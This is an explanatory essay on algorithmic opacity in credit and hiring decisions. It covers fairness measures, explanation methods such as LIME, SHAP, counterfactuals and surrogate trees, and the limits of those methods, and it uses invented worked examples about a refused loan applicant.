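# Explaining Algorithms or Changing How They Are Used: Technical and Sociotechnical Responses to Algorithmic Opacity

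## What is algorithmic opacity, and when is an algorithmic decision unjust?

Algorithmic opacity means that the people who use an algorithm, oversee it or are affected by it cannot tell how it reaches its results. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning an input into an output. Programmers once wrote most algorithms by hand, but many now come from machine learning, in which a computer derives a set of rules, called a model, from many past cases. Banks, employers, courts and welfare agencies use models to score people, and use the scores to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, bail or a benefit.

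Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan and is refused. She knows her own finances, and the bank's letter mentions an "insufficient score", but she does not know which data about her the bank used, whether they are right, or how much each item counted. The branch clerk can see that she scored 540 and that the cut-off is 580. But the bank bought the model from an outside firm, and the clerk cannot explain why the score is 540 and not 600. The developer at that firm can read the code and every number in the model. But if the model combines several hundred inputs through thousands of small rules, even the developer cannot explain why this applicant's combination of inputs led to a score below the cut-off. The developer also does not know that she missed payments during a stay in hospital.

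### Where opacity comes from

These people face different obstacles. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced such obstacles to three sources: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and complexity beyond human reasoning.

Some algorithms are opaque because their owners choose to keep them secret. Danaher (2016), in *What's happening inside the black box?*, an exposition of Burrell's article, gives the two usual reasons: the model is a valuable trade secret, and people who knew how it worked might "game" it by adjusting their data to get a better result. Opacity can also come from a lack of skill, which nobody chooses. Even if every bank published its code, most applicants would not understand it, because reading code is a specialist skill. Complexity would remain a problem even if every applicant were a programmer, since a model may draw on billions of examples with thousands of properties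 each, and its rules change during training. Burrell, in a passage that *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes, described a mismatch between this kind of mathematics and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". A black-box model is one whose workings people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret.

Sorting opacity by source is useful because the remedies differ. Writers who use Burrell's scheme disagree about which source is hardest to remove. Danaher thinks secrecy should be the easiest to deal with, since people created it and can undo it, for instance by appointing auditors to examine algorithms much as regulators examine medicines. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) and *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) predict that secrecy will be hard to remove, the former because companies and governments have clear interests in keeping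 it. Both views can be right, because the obstacle to removing secrecy is political, and such obstacles can be large.

Where opacity comes from a lack of skill, the proposals are better teaching, specialist journalists, and independent experts who advise the people affected. There is more disagreement about complexity. Danaher thinks the only solution is to redesign the system, and *The Tyranny of Data?* likewise recommends models that people can understand, though these may be less accurate. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* is more optimistic that complex systems can come with explanations. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that technical opacity is often overstated, because a firm can disclose a good deal about even an intricate model, including the character of its training data and its main design choices.

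### Two responses

In a technology-centred response to opacity, developers add a method that explains the model's outputs, or they replace the model with one that people can read. A sociotechnical response addresses the whole arrangement of model, staff, rules and institutions. If a bank uses a model to assess loan applications, for example, it might require a clerk to review each refusal, the law might give applicants a right to appeal, or an outside body might audit the results.

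The two responses overlap. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe, 2021), a review of 310 articles, draws a similar distinction in work on fairness. On the technical view, fairness comes from means such as extra criteria inside the algorithm, while on the sociotechnical view it comes from algorithmic and organisational means together, which can include a good explanation. The two camps disagree about whether work on the model is enough. Dolata and colleagues also warn against purely social remedies that ignore how the algorithm works, such as a law that forbids organisations to collect data on gender or ethnicity when the technical methods for preventing discrimination need those data.

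In Burrell's terms, a technology-centred response addresses complexity directly, and it addresses lack of skill if the explanation is in plain language. It does little about secrecy, since a bank that hides its model can hide the explanation too. Sociotechnical responses can address secrecy through law or an auditor with access, and they can make up for lack of skill by giving the applicant help from someone with the skill. They do not make the model less complex, but they can sometimes work without anyone understanding it, as when an outcome audit checks a system's results across people and groups.

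The best-known reason to doubt that seeing the model is enough comes from *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2016), which sets out ten limits of transparency. Ananny and Crawford observe that people who call for transparency sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) highlight two further assumptions that Ananny and Crawford reject: that a system stays the same while people look at it, and that the people looking have power, when often others have power over them.

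Even if the bank publishes its entire model, the applicant still cannot make the bank drop an input or reopen her file, and the bank may retrain the model next month. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, build on the same argument and add that published code achieves little without a critical audience able and willing to use it. Murray-Rust and colleagues find the same fault in most work on explaining AI, which they consider hard for lay people to understand, confined to the inside of the model, and unconnected to any means of changing the decision. A company's disclosures can also draw attention away from questions about its power, a risk that *Rideshare Transparency* (2024) calls "transparency washing".

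This argument is conceptual, and it supports only the conclusion that seeing inside an algorithmic system does not guarantee control over it. Such visibility clearly helps in some cases, though how often remains an open question. For example, an applicant who learns that her file contains somebody else's bankruptcy can contest the error, provided someone at the bank will deal with her complaint.

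Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, argue against two attitudes. What they call sociotechnical dogmatism is the faith that better technology will eventually solve social problems, including those that technology has made worse. Sociotechnical scepticism treats technology chiefly as a source of harm, and in its strong form rejects the idea that measurement can help against injustice. They present both as ideal types that few people hold in full.

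Watson and colleagues consider technological fixes useful and sometimes necessary, but insufficient. One reason is that definitions of fairness conflict mathematically, and no formula can settle which should prevail. Another is that many harms arise from the way people, organisations and software interact, so repairing one component will miss them. They also worry that the bias-checking kits Microsoft, Google, Amazon and IBM offer may give users a false sense of security.

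A central complaint about automated decisions is that models derive their rules from records full of past prejudice. Defenders of these systems reply that, if so, taking the decision away from the model may return it to the institutions that produced the prejudice, whose reasoning is not always open to inspection either. They argue that each system should be compared with its actual alternative, which is usually a rule-bound bureaucracy and not a wise individual judge.

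The reply works well against someone who wants to abolish the model. It is weaker against someone who wants to keep the model and add a way to appeal its decisions, as many critics of technical fixes do. Watson and colleagues recommend what they call sociotechnical pragmatism, which is compatible with that view. It means deciding case by case, trying both technical and institutional changes, and being open about the drawbacks of each. This advice is hard to disagree with, but that may be a weakness, because it does not tell a regulator which trade-off to accept. Watson and colleagues concede that no answer holds in every context.

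### Four kinds of unjust decision

A decision can be unjust even if everyone understands it, and opacity does not by itself make a decision unsound. Judging whether technical or sociotechnical responses reduce injustice therefore requires a definition of an unjust decision. The term is used for at least four different things.

A decision can be wrong by its own rules because it rests on a wrong fact or a wrong prediction. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it may refuse the applicant because a credit agency has confused her with someone with the same name, or because it wrongly predicts from an accurate record that she won't repay. She can often prove a factual error with a document, but a wrong prediction is much harder to expose because she never gets the loan, so nobody finds out whether she would have repaid it.

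A rule can also be unjustifiable when the facts and the forecast are both right. Suppose the model marks people down for shopping at discount stores. This may improve its forecasts, but the objection is that where a person buys groceries is not a proper reason to refuse her credit. Employment law has a similar test. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) asks whether any given screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows, a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that not even the employer can adequately explain, which makes it hard for the employer to defend the rule.

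Discrimination is a third kind. Watson and colleagues describe a résumé-screening tool that Amazon developed, with rules drawn from the résumés of past hires. It favoured men and downgraded applications containing words associated with women. Deleting the applicant's gender from the data does not fix this, because other inputs, called proxy features, can stand in for it, such as the name of a women's college. Watson and colleagues also cite Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), who found racial bias in a health screening algorithm that affects millions of Americans. Simulations suggested that correcting the disparity would nearly triple the number of Black patients receiving attention for chronic illness.

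Finally, a decision can deny the person a fair chance to respond. Dolata and colleagues trace this idea to research on justice in organisations, where procedural fairness means that the people affected receive a justification, can contribute to the decision and can voice concerns. Even if the bank is right that the applicant would default, she still has a complaint if nobody gave her a chance to mention the hospital.

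A single refusal can be unjust in several of these ways at once, but each takes different evidence to detect. The applicant's own file can reveal a factual error. Showing that a rule is indefensible requires knowing the rule. The lack of a hearing is obvious without examining the model. Discrimination often becomes visible only when someone counts decisions across many people.

### Counting errors and approvals

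Counting requires some definitions. Call a prediction positive when the model flags an applicant as a likely defaulter, so that the bank refuses the loan. A false positive is then a person who would have repaid but gets a refusal, and a false negative is a person who gets the loan and defaults. The rates, in the standard form that Dolata and colleagues give, are

- false positive rate = false positives ÷ everyone who would repay
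- false negative rate = false negatives ÷ everyone who would default

The false positive rate is the share of good payers whom the bank refuses, not the share of refusals that are mistaken.

The invented figures below cover two groups of applicants. They depend on how the refused applicants would have behaved, which no real bank knows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
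| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Would repay, but refused (false positives) | 8 | 5 |
| Would default | 20 | 50 |
| Would default, but approved (false negatives) | 4 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 8/80 = 10% | 5/50 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 4/20 = 20% | 10/50 = 20% |
| Approved in total | 72 + 4 = 76 | 45 + 10 = 55 |

Demographic parity requires that groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate, whatever their members would go on to do. The demographic parity ratio measures how far a system falls short of this. It is the approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the advantaged group, so a ratio of 1 would mean parity. Here the ratio is 55/76, or about 0.72.

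In the United States, federal agencies use this ratio to assess hiring under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. They generally treat a selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the table described job applicants, the model would fail this four-fifths rule. An employer whose procedure fails can still try to show that it is job-related and necessary to the business. When there are few applicants, a single hire can change the ratio a lot. An employer who hires three of four men and two of four women has a ratio of 0.67, and hiring a third woman would raise it to 1.

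The guidelines may be rescinded. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute against job discrimination. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent its proposal to the White House for review. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that even without the guidelines, employers could still be held liable for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group.

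The model in the table treats the two groups equally when judged by error rates. A model that beats chance refuses defaulters more often than good payers, so if its error rates are the same for both groups, it must refuse a larger share of the group with the higher base rate of default. The bank can equalise the approval rates only by making the error rates unequal, for example by refusing more of the good payers in Group A or approving more of the defaulters in Group B.

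The groups also differ in the share of refusals that go to people who would have repaid, which is 8 of 24 (one in three) in Group A and 5 of 45 (one in nine) in Group B. Watson and colleagues mention a 2018 tutorial that surveyed 21 definitions of algorithmic fairness, and they cite proofs that many popular ones are incompatible except in trivial cases.

A bad result on one measure is therefore weak evidence of injustice. Cofone and Strandburg instead treat large gaps between groups, and errors that run mostly in one direction, as warning signs that the decision-maker should have to explain. An outsider can detect these signs without seeing inside the model.

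## How do methods for explaining a black-box model work?

A bank can keep a black-box model and still give some account of its outputs by adding a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has run. An analyst runs cases through the model, records the outputs, and infers from the pattern how the inputs affect them. Most of these methods only require running the model, so the analyst does not need to understand its code. A different approach is to replace the black box with a model that people can read.

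The best-known methods are several years old and still in use. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial regulators, lists SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations. Two August 2026 papers on credit models, *How Simple Can It Get?* and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, describe LIME and SHAP as widely used. SHAP seems to be more common in practice. According to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), lenders have widely adopted it for credit risk, while LIME has been used in prototypes.

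The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that 81% of those using AI had some method of explaining it. Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, were used by 64%, and 72% ranked inputs by their overall importance. These are shares of firms, not of decisions, and the survey covered every use of AI, not only lending. The next survey closed on 31 July 2026, and its results are due by the end of the year, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026).

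### One applicant and three inputs

The woman whose bank refused her a loan scored 540 against a cut-off of 580. Suppose the bank's model has only three inputs: yearly income, outstanding debt, and whether the applicant's postcode is north or south of a river. She earns £34,000, owes £12,000 and lives in the south. For comparison, the analyst picks a typical applicant who earns £40,000, owes £6,000, lives in the north and scores 630.

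The analyst then makes up cases that keep some of the woman's values and take the rest from the typical applicant. Three inputs allow eight such combinations. The table gives the black box's score for each, and its last two columns are for LIME. All the figures are invented.

| Her own values kept | Black-box score | Weight in LIME | Score from LIME's linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, postcode | 540 | 1 | 544 |
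| Debt, postcode | 564 | 1/2 | 568 |
| Income, postcode | 594 | 1/2 | 586 |
| Income, debt | 588 | 1/2 | 580 |
| Postcode | 618 | 1/4 | 610 |
| Debt | 612 | 1/4 | 604 |
| Income | 606 | 1/4 | 622 |
| None | 630 | 1/8 | 646 |

Her lower income takes 24 points off her score, whatever her debt and postcode. The effect of her debt is harder to assess because it depends on her postcode. For someone otherwise typical, owing £12,000 instead of £6,000 takes off 18 points north of the river (630 to 612) but 54 points south of it (618 to 564), where she lives. There is therefore no obvious way to divide the lost points between debt and postcode, and LIME and SHAP divide them differently.

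### LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) reasoned that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single case. Their method, local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME), has four steps.

1. Perturb the case. The analyst makes variants by switching some inputs off. In a text, that means deleting words, and here it means substituting the typical applicant's value. LIME normally draws variants at random, 5,000 of them in one of Ribeiro and colleagues' timings, but three switches allow only eight, so the analyst can use each one once.
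2. Run every variant through the black box and record its score.
3. Give each variant a weight that falls with its distance from the real case.
4. Fit a small linear model to the weighted scores.

The explanation is the simple model g that solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where x is the applicant, f is the black box and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. L measures how badly g imitates f near the applicant:

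L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is a variant, z′ is its list of switches, D is the variant's distance from the applicant, and σ controls how fast the weights πₓ fall as D grows. In the table, D² is the number of inputs the analyst has switched off, and σ is set so that each input switched off halves the weight.

The best-fitting linear model starts from 646 and subtracts 24 points for her income, 42 for her debt and 36 for her postcode. These three deductions are feature attributions, which measure each input's influence on the output. Ribeiro and colleagues used Ω to cap the number of inputs in the explanation. With a cap of two, the explanation would omit her income, even though it lowered her score by 24 points.

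The linear model gives her 544 instead of 540 because a sum of separate effects cannot capture that debt lowers the score more in the south. Its errors are larger for the variants least like her, which have low weights. Debt's estimated effect also depends on σ. It would be −36 if every variant counted equally, and it approaches −54 as the weights concentrate on her own case.

For numerical data, the analyst can alter the values slightly instead of switching them off. The linear model then gives rates of change. For applicants similar to this one, each extra £1,000 of debt subtracts 9 points and each extra £1,000 of income adds 4.

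Ribeiro and colleagues showed how such attributions can expose a bad model. They used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted online posts as Christian or atheist with 94% accuracy on test data. The explanations revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. A developer can recognise that fault at once, but it is less clear that a loan applicant could do much with a list of weights.

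### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who contributed to it. Here the players are the three inputs, and the payoff is the 90-point gap between the typical applicant's 630 and the woman's 540. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built SHAP on this idea, which a few earlier explanation methods had also used.

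The analyst starts from the typical applicant and switches in the woman's own values one at a time, noting how far the score moves at each step. The size of each step can depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. In symbols, the attribution for input i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the full set of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the woman's values. With three inputs, the fraction is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/6 for each of the two cases in which it comes second, and 1/3 when it comes last. The scores in the table then give

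- income: (606 − 630)/3 + (588 − 612)/6 + (594 − 618)/6 + (540 − 564)/3 = −8 − 4 − 4 − 8 = −24
- debt: (612 − 630)/3 + (588 − 606)/6 + (564 − 618)/6 + (540 − 594)/3 = −6 − 3 − 9 − 18 = −36
- postcode: (618 − 630)/3 + (594 − 606)/6 + (564 − 612)/6 + (540 − 588)/3 = −4 − 2 − 8 − 16 = −30

The three attributions add up to −90, which is exactly the gap. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and LIME's attributions lack it here. Lundberg and Lee also define two other properties, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an absent input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that an input's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. They show that, among methods that add up one number per input, only the Shapley values have all three properties.

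They also show that LIME's procedure yields the Shapley values if the analyst changes the weights. In the table, the six middle rows would have to count equally and the linear model would have to match the first and last rows exactly. This version, Kernel SHAP, can estimate the values from a sample of the combinations. That is useful because the number of combinations doubles with every input, so three inputs need 8 runs of the model, but thirty would need more than a billion. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) also describes Tree SHAP, a fast method for models that consist of decision trees. Many of the models in use are of this kind. In the Bank of England survey, the most common type, with 32% of use cases, was gradient boosting, which typically adds up many small trees.

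The proof of uniqueness holds only once the analyst has chosen a baseline to compare the applicant with, and a different baseline can change the explanation even when the model and the applicant stay the same. So far the baseline has been a typical applicant from the north. Suppose the analyst instead uses someone from the south with the same typical income and debt, who scores 618. Income still gets −24, but debt now gets −54 and postcode gets 0, because the applicant and the new baseline have the same postcode.

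Lundberg and Lee use the model's average output as the baseline, which analysts in practice calculate over a sample of applicants. If that sample were half the northern comparison case and half the southern one, the baseline would be 624 and the attributions would be −24, −45 and −15. Each set of attributions is correct for its own baseline, so a bank that reports SHAP values without the baseline has left out part of the explanation.

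The explanation also depends on how switched-off inputs are handled. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses the expected score given the remaining inputs, so if people in the south tend to earn less, a southern postcode should lower the expected income. The usual shortcut, also used in the calculation above, ignores such links by treating the inputs as independent.

### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant may care less about how the points divide than about what would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed answering that question directly. Their example is a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. To find such a statement, the analyst looks for the smallest change to the case that produces the wanted result, solving

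argmin over x′, max over λ, of [ λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

where x is the applicant as she is and x′ is an altered version of her. Let f(x′) be the decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, so that the wanted result y′ is 1. The first term penalises a failure to reach approval, and the second penalises distance from the real applicant. In practice the analyst raises λ step by step until x′ comes close enough to the target.

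Distance needs a common scale for pounds of income and pounds of debt. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, the median distance of applicants from the middle value. A change therefore counts as large if few people differ that much. This formula also favours answers that alter only one or two inputs, which are easier to understand. Suppose the deviation is £5,000 for income and £3,000 for debt. A postcode has no natural scale, so the analyst has to choose a figure, say 1.

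| Single change that leads to approval | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode in the north instead of the south | 588 | 1 |
| Debt of £7,500 instead of £12,000 | just over 580 | 1.5 |
| Income of £44,000 instead of £34,000 | 580 | 2 |

For an applicant who was refused a loan, the closest counterfactual is that she would have got it if she had lived across the river. She can hardly act on that, since moving house to get a loan makes little sense. The next closest is that she would have got the loan if her debt had been £7,500, and she may be able to pay off the £4,500 needed to reach that level.

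Some suggested changes are impossible, not just impractical. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They then looked for the smallest changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. The three white students' changes involved only their exam scores, while the two Black students' changes also included becoming white. The choice of distance formula affected these results too. With a cruder formula, the closest change for one student included a grade average of −1.6.

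An analyst can stop the search from returning such results. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) treats income and debt-to-income ratio as things an applicant can change. It penalizes changes to gender, interest rate and loan purpose with a weight of 100 million, which in effect fixes them. If the analyst fixed postcode in the same way, the woman would hear only about her debt.

This gives her better advice but leaves out evidence. Wachter and colleagues want counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time. The debt result helps her next time, and the postcode result gives her grounds to contest the refusal because it proves that where she lives affected it. A letter that mentions only debt is no evidence that postcode was irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which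 would let her have both results.

Sometimes no change an applicant can make would lead to approval. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) gives a simple example. A lender gives one point for each of three things an applicant can achieve, deducts 1.5 points for a trait she cannot change, and requires three points for a loan. An applicant with the trait can score at most 1.5 points, so she cannot get the loan. But if a linear model has at least one input that affects the score and that people can change without limit, everyone has some route to approval, though it may be unrealistic.

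### Global surrogates

LIME's linear model is a surrogate model, a readable model that imitates a black box in order to explain it. It is a local surrogate because it covers only cases close to a single applicant, while a global surrogate covers all applicants. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) describes a trade-off in which a surrogate that covers more of the black box's behaviour must be more complex to stay accurate.

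The usual global surrogate is a decision tree, which reaches a prediction through a short series of yes-or-no questions. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built such trees from neural networks in the 1990s. The analyst runs many applicants through the black box and trains the tree to predict the black box's decisions rather than whether the applicants later repaid. Because the black box will label any case, the analyst can also invent as many extra applicants as the tree needs. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, generate new cases for the branches that have too few.

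Suppose the analyst limits the tree to two questions. The first is whether the applicant owes more than £10,000. If she does, the second is whether she lives in the south. The analyst then tests the tree on 40 new applicants.

| Branch of the tree | Tree's verdict | Applicants | Black box approves | Tree and black box agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt of £10,000 or less | Approve | 20 | 18 | 18 |
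| Debt above £10,000, north | Approve | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Debt above £10,000, south | Refuse | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Fidelity is the share of test cases in which the surrogate T gives the same output as the black box f:

fidelity = (number of test cases x with T(x) = f(x)) ÷ (number of test cases)

Here it is 34/40, or 85%. Craven and Shavlik's trees reached 86% to 96% on four datasets, with tasks such as predicting heart disease and inferring the party of members of Congress from their votes.

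A surrogate with high fidelity closely matches the black box, but the black box may be inaccurate. In one test on 97 prostate cancer cases, Bastani and colleagues used the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both false alarms and missed cases. Their tree scored 0.90 at matching the black box, which scored only 0.75 against the patients' true results.

High fidelity also does not show that the two models work the same way. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, which is agreement on outputs, from internal fidelity, which is agreement on how the models arrive at them. The tree above does not use income, though the black box uses it for every applicant.

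*Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) stresses that a surrogate is distinct from the model it imitates. In the woman's case, the tree correctly predicts a refusal because she owes more than £10,000 and lives in the south. She might conclude that paying off £2,000 would get her the loan. But the tree only describes the black box, which still makes the decisions. At a debt of £10,000, the black box gives her a score of 558 and refuses her again.

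### What an applicant, a caseworker and an auditor can learn

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* argues that whether a reason explains anything depends on who is asking and why. The reason has to be relevant to the question, let the person act in a more informed way, and be at least roughly true. These conditions favour different methods for different people.

Counterfactuals help the applicant most because they give her a target, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also think they may suit lay people best. She can see from a SHAP value of −36 for debt that debt was the largest item, but not how much of it to pay off. LIME in its switched-off form has the same drawback. The tree gives her a rough idea of the bank's policy, but the target it gives is wrong in her case.

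For a caseworker reviewing the refusal, LIME and SHAP are more useful because they show which entries in the file to check first. Suppose the caseworker checks the debt and finds that £5,000 of it is a loan the woman has already repaid. With the debt corrected to £7,000, the model gives her a score of 585 and approves her. A counterfactual also helps, by showing how large an error in the file would have to be to change the result. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* reports that some institutions are experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values into prose for call-centre and compliance staff.

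An auditor needs to understand the whole system. Bastani and colleagues point out that local explanations have to be checked one prediction at a time, whereas a global surrogate can be inspected once. The tree would show the auditor that the bank treats people with large debts differently on the two sides of the river, and that postcode may be a proxy for race or religion. SHAP values can give a similar overview if the auditor collects them for many applicants, but the auditor would need to know the baseline, since comparing southern applicants only with other southerners sets every postcode attribution to zero. The auditor would still have to count decisions across groups to establish whether there is discrimination. Wachter and colleagues themselves expect large-scale statistics to be better at uncovering systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

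## What can an explanation miss or get wrong?

An explanation can match a model in nearly every case and still miss all of its unjust decisions. Suppose a bank's black box decides 1,000 loan applications, 800 from a majority group and 200 from a minority. It refuses 40 minority applicants who would have repaid, solely because of their postcode, which here is a proxy for ethnicity. To explain the model, an analyst builds a surrogate, a small decision tree that uses only income and debt. The tree makes the same decision as the black box for everyone except those 40 applicants, whom it would approve.

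| | Majority | Minority | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Black box approves | 560 | 100 | 660 |
| Surrogate approves | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Surrogate and black box agree | 800 | 160 | 960 |
| Fidelity | 100% | 80% | 96% |

The tree's fidelity of 96% equals the best that Craven and Shavlik's trees achieved. But the tree does not use postcode, and an auditor relying on it would conclude that the bank approves 70% of each group. The black box actually approves 70% of the majority and 50% of the minority, a demographic parity ratio of 0.71. The analyst also has little reason to add a question about postcode, since it would make the tree longer and could raise fidelity by at most four points.

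The fidelity figure doesn't show which applicants the 40 mismatches affect, so it would also be 96% if they fell at random across all applicants. With a separate figure for each group, the auditor would at least know where to look. A SHAP explanation for one of the 40 would probably help too, if the baseline included people from other postcodes. The quickest check would be to count the black box's own approvals in each group, which the auditor can do without explaining the model.

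### Fidelity that differs between groups

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove a result that shows exactly how far a surrogate can mislead in this way. Write 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, let B(x) be the black box's decision on applicant x, and let E(x) be the surrogate's. A model's parity gap is its approval rate for the minority minus its approval rate for the majority. Then

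gap of E − gap of B = (average of E(x) − B(x) in the minority) − (average of E(x) − B(x) in the majority)

In the example, the right-hand side is 40/200 − 0, or 0.20. The surrogate's gap is 0 and the black box's is −0.20, so none of the black box's gap appears in the surrogate. The direction of the errors matters. If the tree had wrongly approved 20 minority applicants and wrongly refused 20 others, its fidelity for the minority would still be 80%, but its approval rate would be correct.

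To find out how large such differences are in practice, Balagopalan and colleagues tested four explanation methods: LIME, SHAP, and two global surrogates, one of them a small decision tree. They used four datasets, covering income, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care, and reoffending. For each dataset they trained two black boxes, a neural network and a logistic regression, which is a much simpler model.

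The largest difference came from LIME on the law student data with a neural network as the black box, where fidelity for the worst-served of five racial groups was 21.4 percentage points below the average. The global surrogates' largest shortfall was 13.5 points, also on the law student data. On the intensive care and reoffending data, however, no group fell more than about 1.2 points below the average, and when the black box was a logistic regression, the shortfall stayed below 4 points on every dataset. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority. Retraining the explanation methods on balanced data, or to do better on the cases they got wrong, narrowed some of the differences but did not remove them.

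It is less clear whether such differences lead to worse decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations, and found that larger fidelity gaps between men and women led to larger gaps in the accuracy of the officer's decisions. They estimate that, with some 60,000 applicants a year, more than 200 would get a wrong decision because of the gap. But they based the officer's responses to explanations on experiments with a different task, and they acknowledge that the simulation makes strong assumptions.

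SHAP showed no fidelity gap when it used every input, because its attributions always add up to the model's output and so reproduce each person's score exactly. Gaps appeared when the explanation used only some of the inputs, as explanations for people often do. Reproducing a score exactly is still a weak test of whether an explanation describes how the model works.

### Methods that disagree about the same prediction

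People might reasonably trust an explanation of a decision more if several explanation methods agreed on it. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) investigated how often the methods agree. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled a loan refusal for which one method showed a past bankruptcy counting towards refusal and another showed it counting towards approval.

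The data scientists did not mind if the numbers differed, since 24 of the 25 thought that numbers from different methods were not comparable. They cared about which inputs came out on top, in what order, and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) ÷ k

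By this standard, LIME and SHAP agree about the woman whose bank refused her a loan, because both rank debt first and postcode second. But with a southern baseline, SHAP's attribution for postcode is zero. SHAP's top two inputs are then debt and income, so for k = 2 its agreement with LIME falls to 1/2.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and a range of models. One dataset concerned COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Although this dataset had only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked them in roughly opposite orders for some defendants when applied to a neural network trained on it. The methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with twenty inputs, and more for neural networks than for logistic regression. But LIME and SHAP ranked the regions of photographs almost identically.

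In one study, about two dozen researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations and were asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Explanations can disagree without any of them being wrong. LIME and SHAP, for example, measure different things, and both can be correct, but a bar chart of attributions rarely makes clear what it measures. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. This would spare users some confusion, but methods that agree can still miss the same things.

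### What attributions cannot establish

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) raises a more basic objection. People often read an attribution as a statement about what would happen if an input changed. For example, they take a negative number for debt to mean that less debt would raise the score. The paper proves that, for a large class of methods and models, this inference can be no better than a guess.

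The proof covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate effects, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, a method common for neural networks.

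A model with only one input shows the problem. Suppose a lender's score depends only on debt. The baseline applicant owes £6,000 and scores 618, while the woman owes £12,000 and scores 564. Any complete method must give her debt an attribution of 564 − 618 = −54, whatever the model does at other levels of debt. The two models below both fit these facts.

| Debt | Score in model 1 | Score in model 2 |
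|---|---|---|
| £6,000 (baseline) | 618 | 618 |
| £10,000 | 582 | 540 |
| £11,000 | 573 | 552 |
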